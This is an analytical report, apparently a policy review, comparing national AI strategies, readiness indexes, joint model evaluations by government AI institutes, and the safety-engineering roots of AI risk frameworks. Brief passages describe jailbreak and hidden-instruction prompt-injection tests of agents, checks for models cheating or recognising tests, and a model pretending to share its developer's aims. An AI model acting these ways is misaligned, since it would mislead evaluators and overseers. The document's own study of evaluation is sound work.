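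The study's charts show how many strategies contained each theme in each year, without adjusting for the total number of strategies that year. A theme present in every strategy would appear 18 times in 2019 and 9 times in 2020, so its line would fall by half even though its share had not changed. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem, but they decided against percentages because the groups are so small that a theme could easily be in 0% or 100% of strategies in a year like 2017. Pooling the years into two periods would help, as there are 26 strategies from before 2020 and 48 from 2020 onwards.

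Even without yearly figures, the overall counts limit how much strategies could have converged on the most common themes. Only three strategies lack support for research. Even if all three date from before 2020, 23 of the 26 early strategies, or 88%, had it. By the same reasoning, at least 20 of the 26, or 77%, promised ethical use. On research support, governments were alike almost from the start and had little room to converge. The count for human rights is less informative, because all 23 strategies with that goal could date from before 2020, or all from later.

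The codes also record only whether a theme is present, so one sentence about research earns the same score as a funded programme with a timetable. Two governments' spending on research could therefore diverge widely while their scores stay identical.

A better test of convergence would compare each country's first strategy with its update. Most major economies had updated their strategies or were doing so in 2025, and Faveri and Bhasin report that the new versions give more weight to computing power, control of national data, and safety. They recommend adding these topics to the list of themes in future work. Without them, the counts can't show whether governments are converging on their newest priorities.

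Including only strategies available in English may make national strategies look more alike than they are. Faveri and Bhasin write that they excluded 11 strategies in other languages, but their country list marks 20. These include the strategies of six of the eight Spanish-speaking Latin American countries that had one available. Governments that publish in English may be writing partly for foreign readers. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published in English to become more visible in international rankings, even when they had hardly any budget to carry out the strategy.

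### Who writes the questions

Country readiness assessments resemble one another for a simpler reason, which is that many countries use the same questionnaire. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) groups its questions into five dimensions:

- **Legal and regulatory:** AI strategy and law, data protection, public purchasing, access to information
- **Social and cultural:** gaps in internet use, public trust, environment, health, cultural heritage
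- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, publications, AI courses, graduates
- **Economic:** AI jobs, company spending on AI, high-tech exports
- **Technical and infrastructural:** internet access, data centres, technical standards, official statistics

Many items in the questionnaire cover first whether a law or policy exists and then what it contains. A country with an AI strategy has to state, for instance, whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and provisions for monitoring, and whether it refers to human rights. Countries also report whether anyone has assessed how well the policy works. These answers can reveal differences that are lost when a policy is coded only as present or absent.

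An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team drawn from government, universities, civil society and business. If the budget is small, one consultant may cover several countries. UNESCO can fill in many of the figures beforehand from international databases, and the country can update them. The result is a national report with a roadmap. UNESCO stresses that the purpose is not to rank countries.

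By 2025, UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on its readiness assessment methodology, largely in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India launched its report in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*). El Salvador also has a report (Digital Watch, *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*).

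These reports share a structure because UNESCO supplied it, so their number shows how far UNESCO's programme has spread, not that the governments independently reached the same view of what readiness means. The reports differ in their answers. The summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country has no finished AI strategy, which a reader would miss by comparing only the report's headings with those of India's.

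However, the questionnaire cannot be the reason most national strategies are alike. UNESCO launched it in December 2022, and 51 of the 74 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's study had appeared by the end of that year.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has run its own assessments since 2024. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that 26 were complete and 10 more were under way by July 2026. The paper neither ranks countries nor adds up their scores. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* sets out the method, which has three pillars: the AI ecosystem, AI for government, and regulation and ethics. UNDP says UNESCO's ethical framework guides the part on ethics, so the two UN questionnaires overlap partly because both draw on that framework.

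UNDP also helps governments write strategies. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* lists assessments and national strategies among the services of a programme that operates in over 40 countries. In Sri Lanka, a UNDP employee says the assessment contributed significantly to the national strategy. When a country's strategy fits its readiness report well, the same agency may have contributed to both.

Other organisations use similar headings. The ITU's framework, updated in January 2026, covers infrastructure, skills, data, governance and innovation, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, explains in its *AI Readiness Assessment Guide* that it developed its questions by reviewing existing literature, benchmarking against leading and emerging AI nations, and consulting members and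 experts. A questionnaire designed this way is likely to repeat much of what earlier ones contain.

### Indexes that produce scores

Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) give countries scores, which makes direct comparison possible.

| Assessment | Main headings | Countries | Scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | legal, social, scientific, economic, technical | nearly 60 by 2025 | no overall score |
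| UNDP | AI ecosystem, AI for government, regulation and ethics | 26 completed, 10 under way | no overall score |
| Oxford Insights | policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, resilience | 195 | yes, with a ranking |
| IMF | digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, regulation and ethics | 174 | yes, from 0 to 1 |

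The BIS, an international bank for central banks, explains that the IMF weights the four components of its index equally and builds them from data that other international institutions collect. The published figures are for 2023.

Oxford Insights changed both its method and what it measures in the 2025 index. The 2024 index covered 188 countries with 40 indicators in three pillars, as the Tashkent Times reported. The 2025 index has 69 indicators in six pillars. Earlier editions rated how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one rates how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public".

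China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese progress and believe China still deserves a higher place. But the later edition has a new question and 29 more indicators, so it is impossible to tell from the ranks alone how much of the rise came from changes in China and how much from changes in the index.

The 2025 ranks also changed soon after publication. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China in 6th place and the Philippines in 49th. Oxford Insights then found errors in its scores, and its corrected edition of January 2026 ranks China 8th and the Philippines 43rd. A trend across editions of this index is weak evidence that countries are converging.

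### Similar pillars, different rankings

Levy Yeyati tested whether the best-known indexes agree on which countries are ready. He began with five: the Oxford and IMF indexes, one from Tortoise Media that emphasises commercial AI, one from Stanford University that emphasises research, and the OECD's Going Digital data. He calculated the correlation between the scores in each pair. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative figure means countries that score high in one index tend to score low in the other.

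The average across the five was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is based on human rights, and an index of AI governance in 40 countries.

| Pair of indexes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

This is partly because the indexes have different purposes. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts them into those that emphasise the development and adoption of AI and those that emphasise governance, ethics and democratic values. The negative correlation in the table is between one index of each kind.

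The averages probably understate how much comparable indexes agree. Four of the ten pairs behind the first average, including the one with the correlation of 0.05, use OECD data on digital technology in general rather than AI. The editions also range from 2023 to 2025.

The number of countries an index covers also affects how closely it matches the others. The Stanford index ranks 36 countries, while the Oxford edition in the comparison ranks 183. When a sample includes countries as far apart in income as Chad and Switzerland, most measures of infrastructure and institutions will put the same countries near the top, because rich countries tend to do well on all of them. Levy Yeyati found that income per head, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, accounts for 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% in the IMF's, but only 3% in Stanford's. The Oxford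 and IMF scores are therefore closely correlated partly because both tend to be higher for richer countries. Levy Yeyati cautions against comparing correlations from samples of different sizes, and recalculating all of them for one common set of countries would give a fairer average.

Indexes still disagree even when they use the same heading. Levy Yeyati compared the parts of six indexes that deal with innovation and research, and found an average correlation of 0.58. Averaging his appendix tables for other topics in the same way gives 0.64 for infrastructure, 0.40 for talent and education, and 0.36 for governance. Infrastructure scores probably agree more because they rely on things that are easy to count, such as internet connections, while governance scores depend on what the compilers consider good governance. Oxford's governance score has a correlation of 0.85 with the IMF's score for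 regulation and ethics, but only 0.02 with the "governance environment" score in the 40-country index.

Estonia and India show what this means for individual countries.

| Index | Countries ranked | Estonia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 36 | 32nd | 4th |
| Tortoise | 83 | 32nd | 10th |
| Responsible AI | 138 | 6th | 25th |
| Oxford Insights (earlier edition) | 183 | 21st | 45th |
| IMF | 174 | 5th | 65th |
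| OECD | 44 | 2nd | 25th |
| AI governance index | 40 | not covered | 34th |

India does best in readiness assessments that emphasise research and companies, which favours a country with a large population and technology sector, while Estonia does best in those that emphasise digital public services and the quality of institutions.

Levy Yeyati measures disagreement as the gap between a country's best and worst rank. The gap is 61 places for India, 30 for Estonia and 4 for the United States. These figures are hard to compare because the lists differ so much in length. Estonia's 32nd place puts it in the top half of Tortoise's list but close to the bottom of Stanford's. If each rank is divided by the length of its list, Estonia ranges from the top 3% to 89% of the way down, and India from 11% to 85%. By that measure, the indexes disagree more about Estonia than about India. (Levy Yeyati's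 appendix has 191 countries for the IMF index instead of 174, but using that number would not change this result.)

Two people can also rank countries differently while accepting every score. The corrected Oxford index for 2025 gives these figures, rounded to whole numbers:

| Pillar | Estonia | India |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 96 | 96 |
| Governance | 90 | 64 |
| Public sector adoption | 100 | 79 |
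| Resilience | 64 | 59 |
| AI infrastructure | 54 | 63 |
| Development and diffusion | 46 | 55 |

A plain average of the six pillars puts Estonia ahead by 75 to 69. Someone who cares mainly about computing power and industry might average only the last two pillars, which puts India ahead by 59 to 50. People who use the same pillars can therefore rank countries differently if they weight the pillars differently. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would still be unclear whether a high score predicts that a country will adopt AI.

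### Investing for the index

Rankings can also influence the policies they measure. Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", spending on what raises their score, such as strategies, patents and prominent institutions, at the expense of what their citizens need. One aim of Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy is to rank among the world's top 15 countries in AI. Levy Yeyati also cites the United Arab Emirates, which set up high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly, in his view, to rise in innovation rankings.

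The Saudi target is good evidence that at least one government pays attention to rankings. The other cases are weaker evidence, because a government can have many reasons to appoint an AI minister, and Levy Yeyati does not test whether spending changes after an index appears. *Are We Ready for AI?*, the version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026, is more cautious, stating in its abstract that flaws in the indexes "might incentivize" this behaviour.

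The incentive is easy to see in the Oxford scores. Egypt has the maximum of 100 for policy capacity, the same as Britain, but 48 for AI infrastructure. Switzerland has 39 for policy capacity and 69 for infrastructure. A government in Egypt's earlier position can write a policy much faster than it can build data centres. If many governments respond by writing policies to satisfy the same list of indicators, their strategies will become more alike, even if little else changes in their countries.

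Oxford Insights invites governments to send in evidence for the next edition of its AI readiness index and also advises them on AI. UNESCO and UNDP do not publish rankings, so they give governments less reason to compete, but their questionnaires still show officials which policies outsiders expect to find.

Levy Yeyati's remedy is to pair a conventional index with an "adaptive" one. Under the adaptive index, every country would report on basics such as digital infrastructure and skills, then choose further modules and weights to suit its own priorities. Each country would measure its progress against its own goals, so it would no longer gain by overtaking another. He would keep the conventional index because countries become harder to compare the more their modules and weights differ.

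## Do government AI institutes test models in the same way?

Country indexes differ partly because their compilers measure different things under the same heading, but AI test results can differ even when institutes give the same questions to the same model. Government institutes saw this in their first joint exercise, in 2024. They have since agreed on many of the rules for running and reporting a test, but on much less about which tests to run or what a result means.

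### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed. All three began as technical safety bodies without regulatory powers, and IAPS finds that they also do the same kinds of work: they research model testing, write guidelines, and bring together companies, researchers and other governments. Safety evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are central to this work. Some analysts object that institutes of this design neglect fairness and bias, duplicate the work of standards bodies, and are too close to industry to be impartial.

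An institute without regulatory powers needs a developer's consent to test a model that is not public. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the British and American institutes had tested an Anthropic model together. But most joint tests by larger groups of institutes have used open-weight models, which anyone can download.

These larger groups work through a network that started in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At the launch, members signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test, according to Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024).

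In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name no longer includes "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. The new name fits what the network had done from the start, since all its joint exercises were mainly about testing methods.

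### One model, three sets of scores

The first exercise is the clearest evidence on whether institutes get the same results, because three of them ran the same tests separately. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, including some unanswerable questions).

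| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | four examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | no examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first test still marked almost three times as many answers wrong as the American one. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final answer. A model that reasons correctly but reaches the length limit before giving its final answer gets no credit. After the institutes corrected for these differences, the largest gap between their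 scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

The institutes used different prompts on the reading test to see how much the prompt affected the score. The American F1 score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gives. The American prompt had both more detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear from the scores which helped more. Both margins of error were under half a point, but they covered only chance variation within one method. A reader of either result alone would not have known that another reasonable prompt could move the score by nine points.

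The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Scoring answers in ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). The prompts were in English and nine other languages, including French and Telugu. On average, human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually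 slightly weaker in languages other than English.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated some of them, so the exercise shows more about scoring and translation than about differences between institutes. A language model graded every answer first, and then people checked the grades. They disagreed with the model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the grading model marked 41 of the tested model's answers as unacceptable, while human reviewers marked 81. Two institutes could therefore report failure rates of 10% and 20% for the same answers if one relied on the grading model and the other on people.

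Human reviewers also disagreed. The English and French answers to a question about disabling copyright protection were similar, but only the French reviewer thought the answer in their language was detailed enough to act on. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

Translation can also change what a question tests. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Canadian law in mind, and pointed out that T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem was no longer a request to break the law. In a French test, a model was supposed to avoid discussing space travel, and it passed only because it wrongly decoded a scrambled question about the first Moon landing.

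### Agents, tools and repeated attempts

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which act through software tools. All ten members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some had a harmful instruction hidden in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures partly measure skill, because an agent also failed if it tried an innocent task but couldn't operate the tools. Low skill can also make a model look safer. The Canadian institute found that hidden instructions worked less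 often in Farsi than in English, and suspected that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi.

Automatic judges did worse on these tasks than on plain conversation. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. For example, the judges classed a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Translation also caused new errors, because a name might change in the task but not in the tool that had to find it.

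Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the part on cybersecurity. They tested two open-weight models on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 of Intercode, both of which consist of hacking puzzles with a hidden string of text to find. Each model had ten attempts per task. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

- **Benchmark:** This mattered most. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, one model solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench.
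- **Temperature** (how random the model's choices are): One model did clearly worse at high settings, while the other hardly changed. The report's summary swaps the two models, but its detailed analyses agree that Model E was the sensitive one.
- **Prompts:** The statistical analysis found no significant effect, although average scores on Intercode fell by up to six points.
- **Tools:** Removing one tool had little effect on success because the agents found ways around it, at the cost of far more computation.
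- **Token limit** (how much text an agent can process): Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens solved almost no more tasks.

Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may respond differently, and the models they tested were already modest for their time. The token limit result is the least likely to hold for current models, because a stronger agent can make better use of a long run.

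The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If an agent solves a task three times out of ten, it scores 30% under an average, 100% under a rule that counts any success, and zero under a majority rule. Two institutes could therefore publish very different scores from identical transcripts.

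The tests themselves had faults. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that use the same benchmark are exposed to the same errors, so they can get matching results that all underestimate a model's abilities.

Smaller groups of institutes continued the work on agents. In June 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a joint evaluation of how agents leak data during ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

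### What the network agreed on

After the San Diego meeting, the network listed its points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check their results for faults, report each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They should also take account of different languages and cultures, and choose settings that suit the aim, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance.

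Most of these points would be uncontroversial in any science. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and added that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The network left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation rest on a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators put first when money and time are short?
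- How much should they disclose about dangerous capabilities?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, such as a customer-service application, and not only the model inside it?

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some answers that members have since proposed. The Canadian institute favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold hazardous datasets and ways of getting round safeguards. The French institute advises evaluators to identify which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Because these papers come from individual institutes, they do not settle the questions for the network.

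In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It builds on a draft from NIST, so other members also get American methods through the network.

Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want to find out the best it can do. Consistent scoring would have prevented much of the trouble with the mathematics scores in 2024. The guidance still permits the kind of difference that produced the nine-point gap in reading, as long as evaluators document what they did.

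Evaluators should not adapt their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because the prompts may come to fit those questions and the score would then exaggerate the model's ability. The guidance suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With a 200-question benchmark, that could leave 50 for the final score. If the model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for all 200 questions. Separating the questions therefore makes the test fairer but can make the score less precise. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they matter less for large benchmarks.

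Evaluators should also check automatic judges' scores against human scores, keep full logs, and record which company hosted the model, since performance can vary between hosts. They should look for cheating, such as the model searching for the answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised the test. There is still no settled way to measure this recognition when the model's output doesn't mention it.

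The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or how to interpret results. It refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to agents. Two governments could therefore follow it fully and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is too dangerous to release. After meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned to work on agents next.

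### What a common method is worth

A shared method is useful even if a better one exists, because it lets people compare results. Llama scored 73.3 on reading with the British prompt and 82.7 with the American one. If Britain had tested Llama with only its own prompt, and the United States had tested a rival model with the American prompt and got 80, the rival would have seemed almost seven points better, even though Llama scored higher with the American prompt. If both institutes had used the plainer British prompt, they might have underestimated both models, but their scores would have been comparable.

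This works only if the method affects the models in similar ways. If the institutes had all used a temperature setting that was too high, Model E would have been at a disadvantage in the cybersecurity tests, and they would all have reported the same misleading gap.

The other benefit is that institutes don't have to repeat one another's work. Ten attempts at each of the 119 cybersecurity tasks take 1,190 runs for one model at one setting. Each run can use up to 2.5 million tokens, so the total can reach almost 3 billion. Other evaluators can also reuse the more than 6,000 prompts that members translated for the multilingual exercise.

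There is some direct evidence that shared methods save time. Members agreed on prompts beforehand and used Inspect, a British software toolkit, for the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the first exercise, but doesn't say by how much. Governments would save more time if they accepted one another's results, but the best-practice document has no procedure for that.

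Some repetition is still worthwhile. Singapore's first mathematics score was six points too low, and the error was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test.

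## Which parts of these frameworks come from older safety engineering?

Engineers in factories, power stations and aviation used many of the steps and duties in AI frameworks long before anyone applied them to AI. If several frameworks took these parts from the same standards, that explains some of their likeness, even if governments never copied one another. The best evidence of borrowing is a citation in the framework itself. It is weaker evidence if the same people helped write both the framework and the older standard, since a person can know a standard without using it. Resemblance alone is usually weaker still, because people facing the same problem can reach the same answer separately.

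### The risk management process

Two international documents describe the process that most AI frameworks follow. ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers only safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two define risk differently. In ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. In Guide 51, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 31000 therefore covers both a bank's risk of losing customers and the risk that a toy chokes a child, while Guide 51 covers only the second.

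Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing risk. The maker of a garden shredder should first try to design it so that no one can reach the blade, then add guards against any remaining danger, and only then rely on warnings. Design comes first because a safe design tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore warnings.

The table sets the steps of ISO 31000 against three AI frameworks.

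| ISO 31000 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | AI Act, Article 9 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set scope and criteria | Map; criteria also under Measure | intended purpose and foreseeable misuse; metrics chosen before testing | developer writes a framework with its own criteria |
| Identify risks | mostly Map | known and reasonably foreseeable risks | listed risks and any others found, with scenarios |
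| Analyse risks | Map and Measure | estimate the risks | test the model; estimate probability and severity |
| Evaluate risks | Measure | judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | compare with the developer's risk tiers, adding a safety margin |
| Treat risks | Manage | design first, then controls, then information | add safeguards and assess again |
| Monitor and review | Measure and Manage | use data collected after sale | monitor after release; review the framework at least yearly |

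NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, cites ISO 31000 for its definition of risk management and a related ISO guide for its definition of residual risk, the risk left after treatment. NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches its framework to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk with the same structure as ISO 31000. The only part of the ISO standard that NIST lists as unmatched is the step on communication and consultation, though the Govern function matches a clause on setting up such communication. The citations show that NIST drew on ISO, which the crosswalk alone would not, since it shows only that the texts overlap.

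Article 9 does not name a source. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) says that the process in the draft Act seems to be inspired by Guide 51. This is a good inference, though it rests on resemblance. The Act's definition of risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, differs from Guide 51's only by the word "an". The official text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, also lists design, controls and information in the same order as Guide 51. Two groups of drafters could easily both decide to identify risks before reducing them, but they are much less likely to choose the same wording and ranking independently. The EU's drafters may, however, have found both in another product law or standard.

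The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce them and start again. The commitments that set out these steps, as reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, do not name an ISO standard. However, the Code's cover lists Marta Ziosi as vice-chair of a working group, and she is also the lead author of *Open Problems*, which is organised around ISO 31000 and Guide 51. That paper came out after the Code, so it shows that a drafter knew the standards but not that she used them.

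The Code also leaves out Guide 51's ranking of safety measures, which puts safe design first. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and limiting access.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations from 1992 have required offshore energy operators to produce safety cases.

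In a safety case, the developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a reactor is acceptably safe to run at a particular site, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The case must also explain why the evidence is good enough. This gives operators more freedom than detailed rules do. A rule might fix the thickness of a wall, but a safety case lets the operator choose another design if it can justify it. In Britain, operators must usually reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

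Safety cases come explicitly from older safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues quote two influential 2024 papers on safety cases for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues point to their use in six British industries, and Buhl and colleagues mention nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research topic.

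Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that the AI versions leave out much of what makes a safety case useful. In older industries, engineers begin the case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI proposals focus on the decision to release a finished model, and their evidence that it is safe is that tests did not find a dangerous capability. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to design decisions that make a crash unlikely, and use tests as only one part of the evidence.

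This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Clymer and colleagues write that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. But if AI companies adopt only the final document, its record in nuclear power is not a strong reason to expect it to work for them.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a fuller version. Its top claim is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. The claims below it cover two dangers: the model could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it might only be pretending to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer presents evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

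The EU's Code has a similar requirement under another name. Before releasing a model, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Ziosi and colleagues question whether even a faithful copy of the safety case would suit AI, because engineers designed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A careful argument about known hazards does not rule out unknown ones, so it could give false confidence in a new kind of model.

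### Graded protection levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. A harmless strain of bacteria needs only basic precautions, while the Ebola virus requires the highest level, with a sealed laboratory and either full-body suits or sealed cabinets. Staff assess the organism to choose the level, and the level determines the precautions.

Anthropic applied this idea to AI in 2023 with its AI Safety Levels, which it described as loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels. A model's dangerous capabilities determine how well Anthropic must protect it from theft and misuse.

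AI frameworks differ from biosafety rules in some important ways. Biosafety rules are based on long experience of which organisms infect people and how, but a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss some of its abilities. Those abilities can also grow after the assessment if someone connects the model to better tools. And biosafety levels are meant to keep an organism inside a laboratory, whereas an AI company wants to give customers access to its model.

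Feakins and colleagues also suggest a comparison with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system has to be. Suppose a chemical plant would explode once every ten years without an automatic shutdown system, and its owner will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown system has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail no more than once in 2,000 times the plant needs it.

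AI levels do not normally include such a figure. They match a level of capability with a set of safeguards, without specifying how often the safeguards may fail. Feakins and colleagues offer the comparison as an analogy, not as evidence that Anthropic drew on integrity levels. (Technology readiness levels are numbered too, but they rate maturity, not danger.)

### Product-safety law

The EU has long regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices in much the same way. The law sets broad safety requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical details. Authorities presume that a manufacturer complies with the law if it follows the official "harmonised" standards. Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, sometimes with an independent "notified body", and adds the CE mark. Authorities can later inspect the product and order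 its withdrawal.

The AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI, with chapters on notified bodies, conformity assessment, certificates and market surveillance. It builds explicitly on existing product laws. The Act lists these laws, and an AI system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component in a product they cover. Article 9 lets companies combine the Act's risk management process with those that other EU laws already require.

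Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, should remove much of the risk, and Article 9 makes the provider look for what remains.

Product law works best when the manufacturer knows what the product is for. The maker of software that ranks job applicants can test it on past applications and consider how an employer might misuse it. A general-purpose model can write poems, software and medical advice, and other companies can build it into products its developer has never seen. The EU therefore put general-purpose models in a separate chapter of the AI Act.

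The frontier rules in that chapter keep the risk steps but don't require a notified body to certify a model before release. Under the Code, the developer sends a report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report on time and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

### Management systems

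ISO 9001, a quality management standard, covers how a company is run, not how good its products are. The company sets a quality policy, assigns responsibilities, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that its management system meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach for organisations that develop or use AI.

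*AI Cards* (2024), a paper on documenting AI risks, notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, follows a structure common to all ISO management system standards. ISO 9001 uses it too, so a company certified to both can often keep one set of procedures for training staff, controlling documents and auditing itself. If Japan and Germany both adopt ISO/IEC 42001, their texts will be alike because they come from the same standard, which follows a template older than most AI policy.

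*AI Cards* reports that researchers have found ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 insufficient to meet the requirements of the AI Act. The difference between ISO 31000 and Guide 51 may be part of the reason. Ziosi and colleagues note that the objectives in ISO/IEC 42001 include accountability, transparency and having enough AI expertise. A company could achieve all three and still expose people to more risk than the Act allows.

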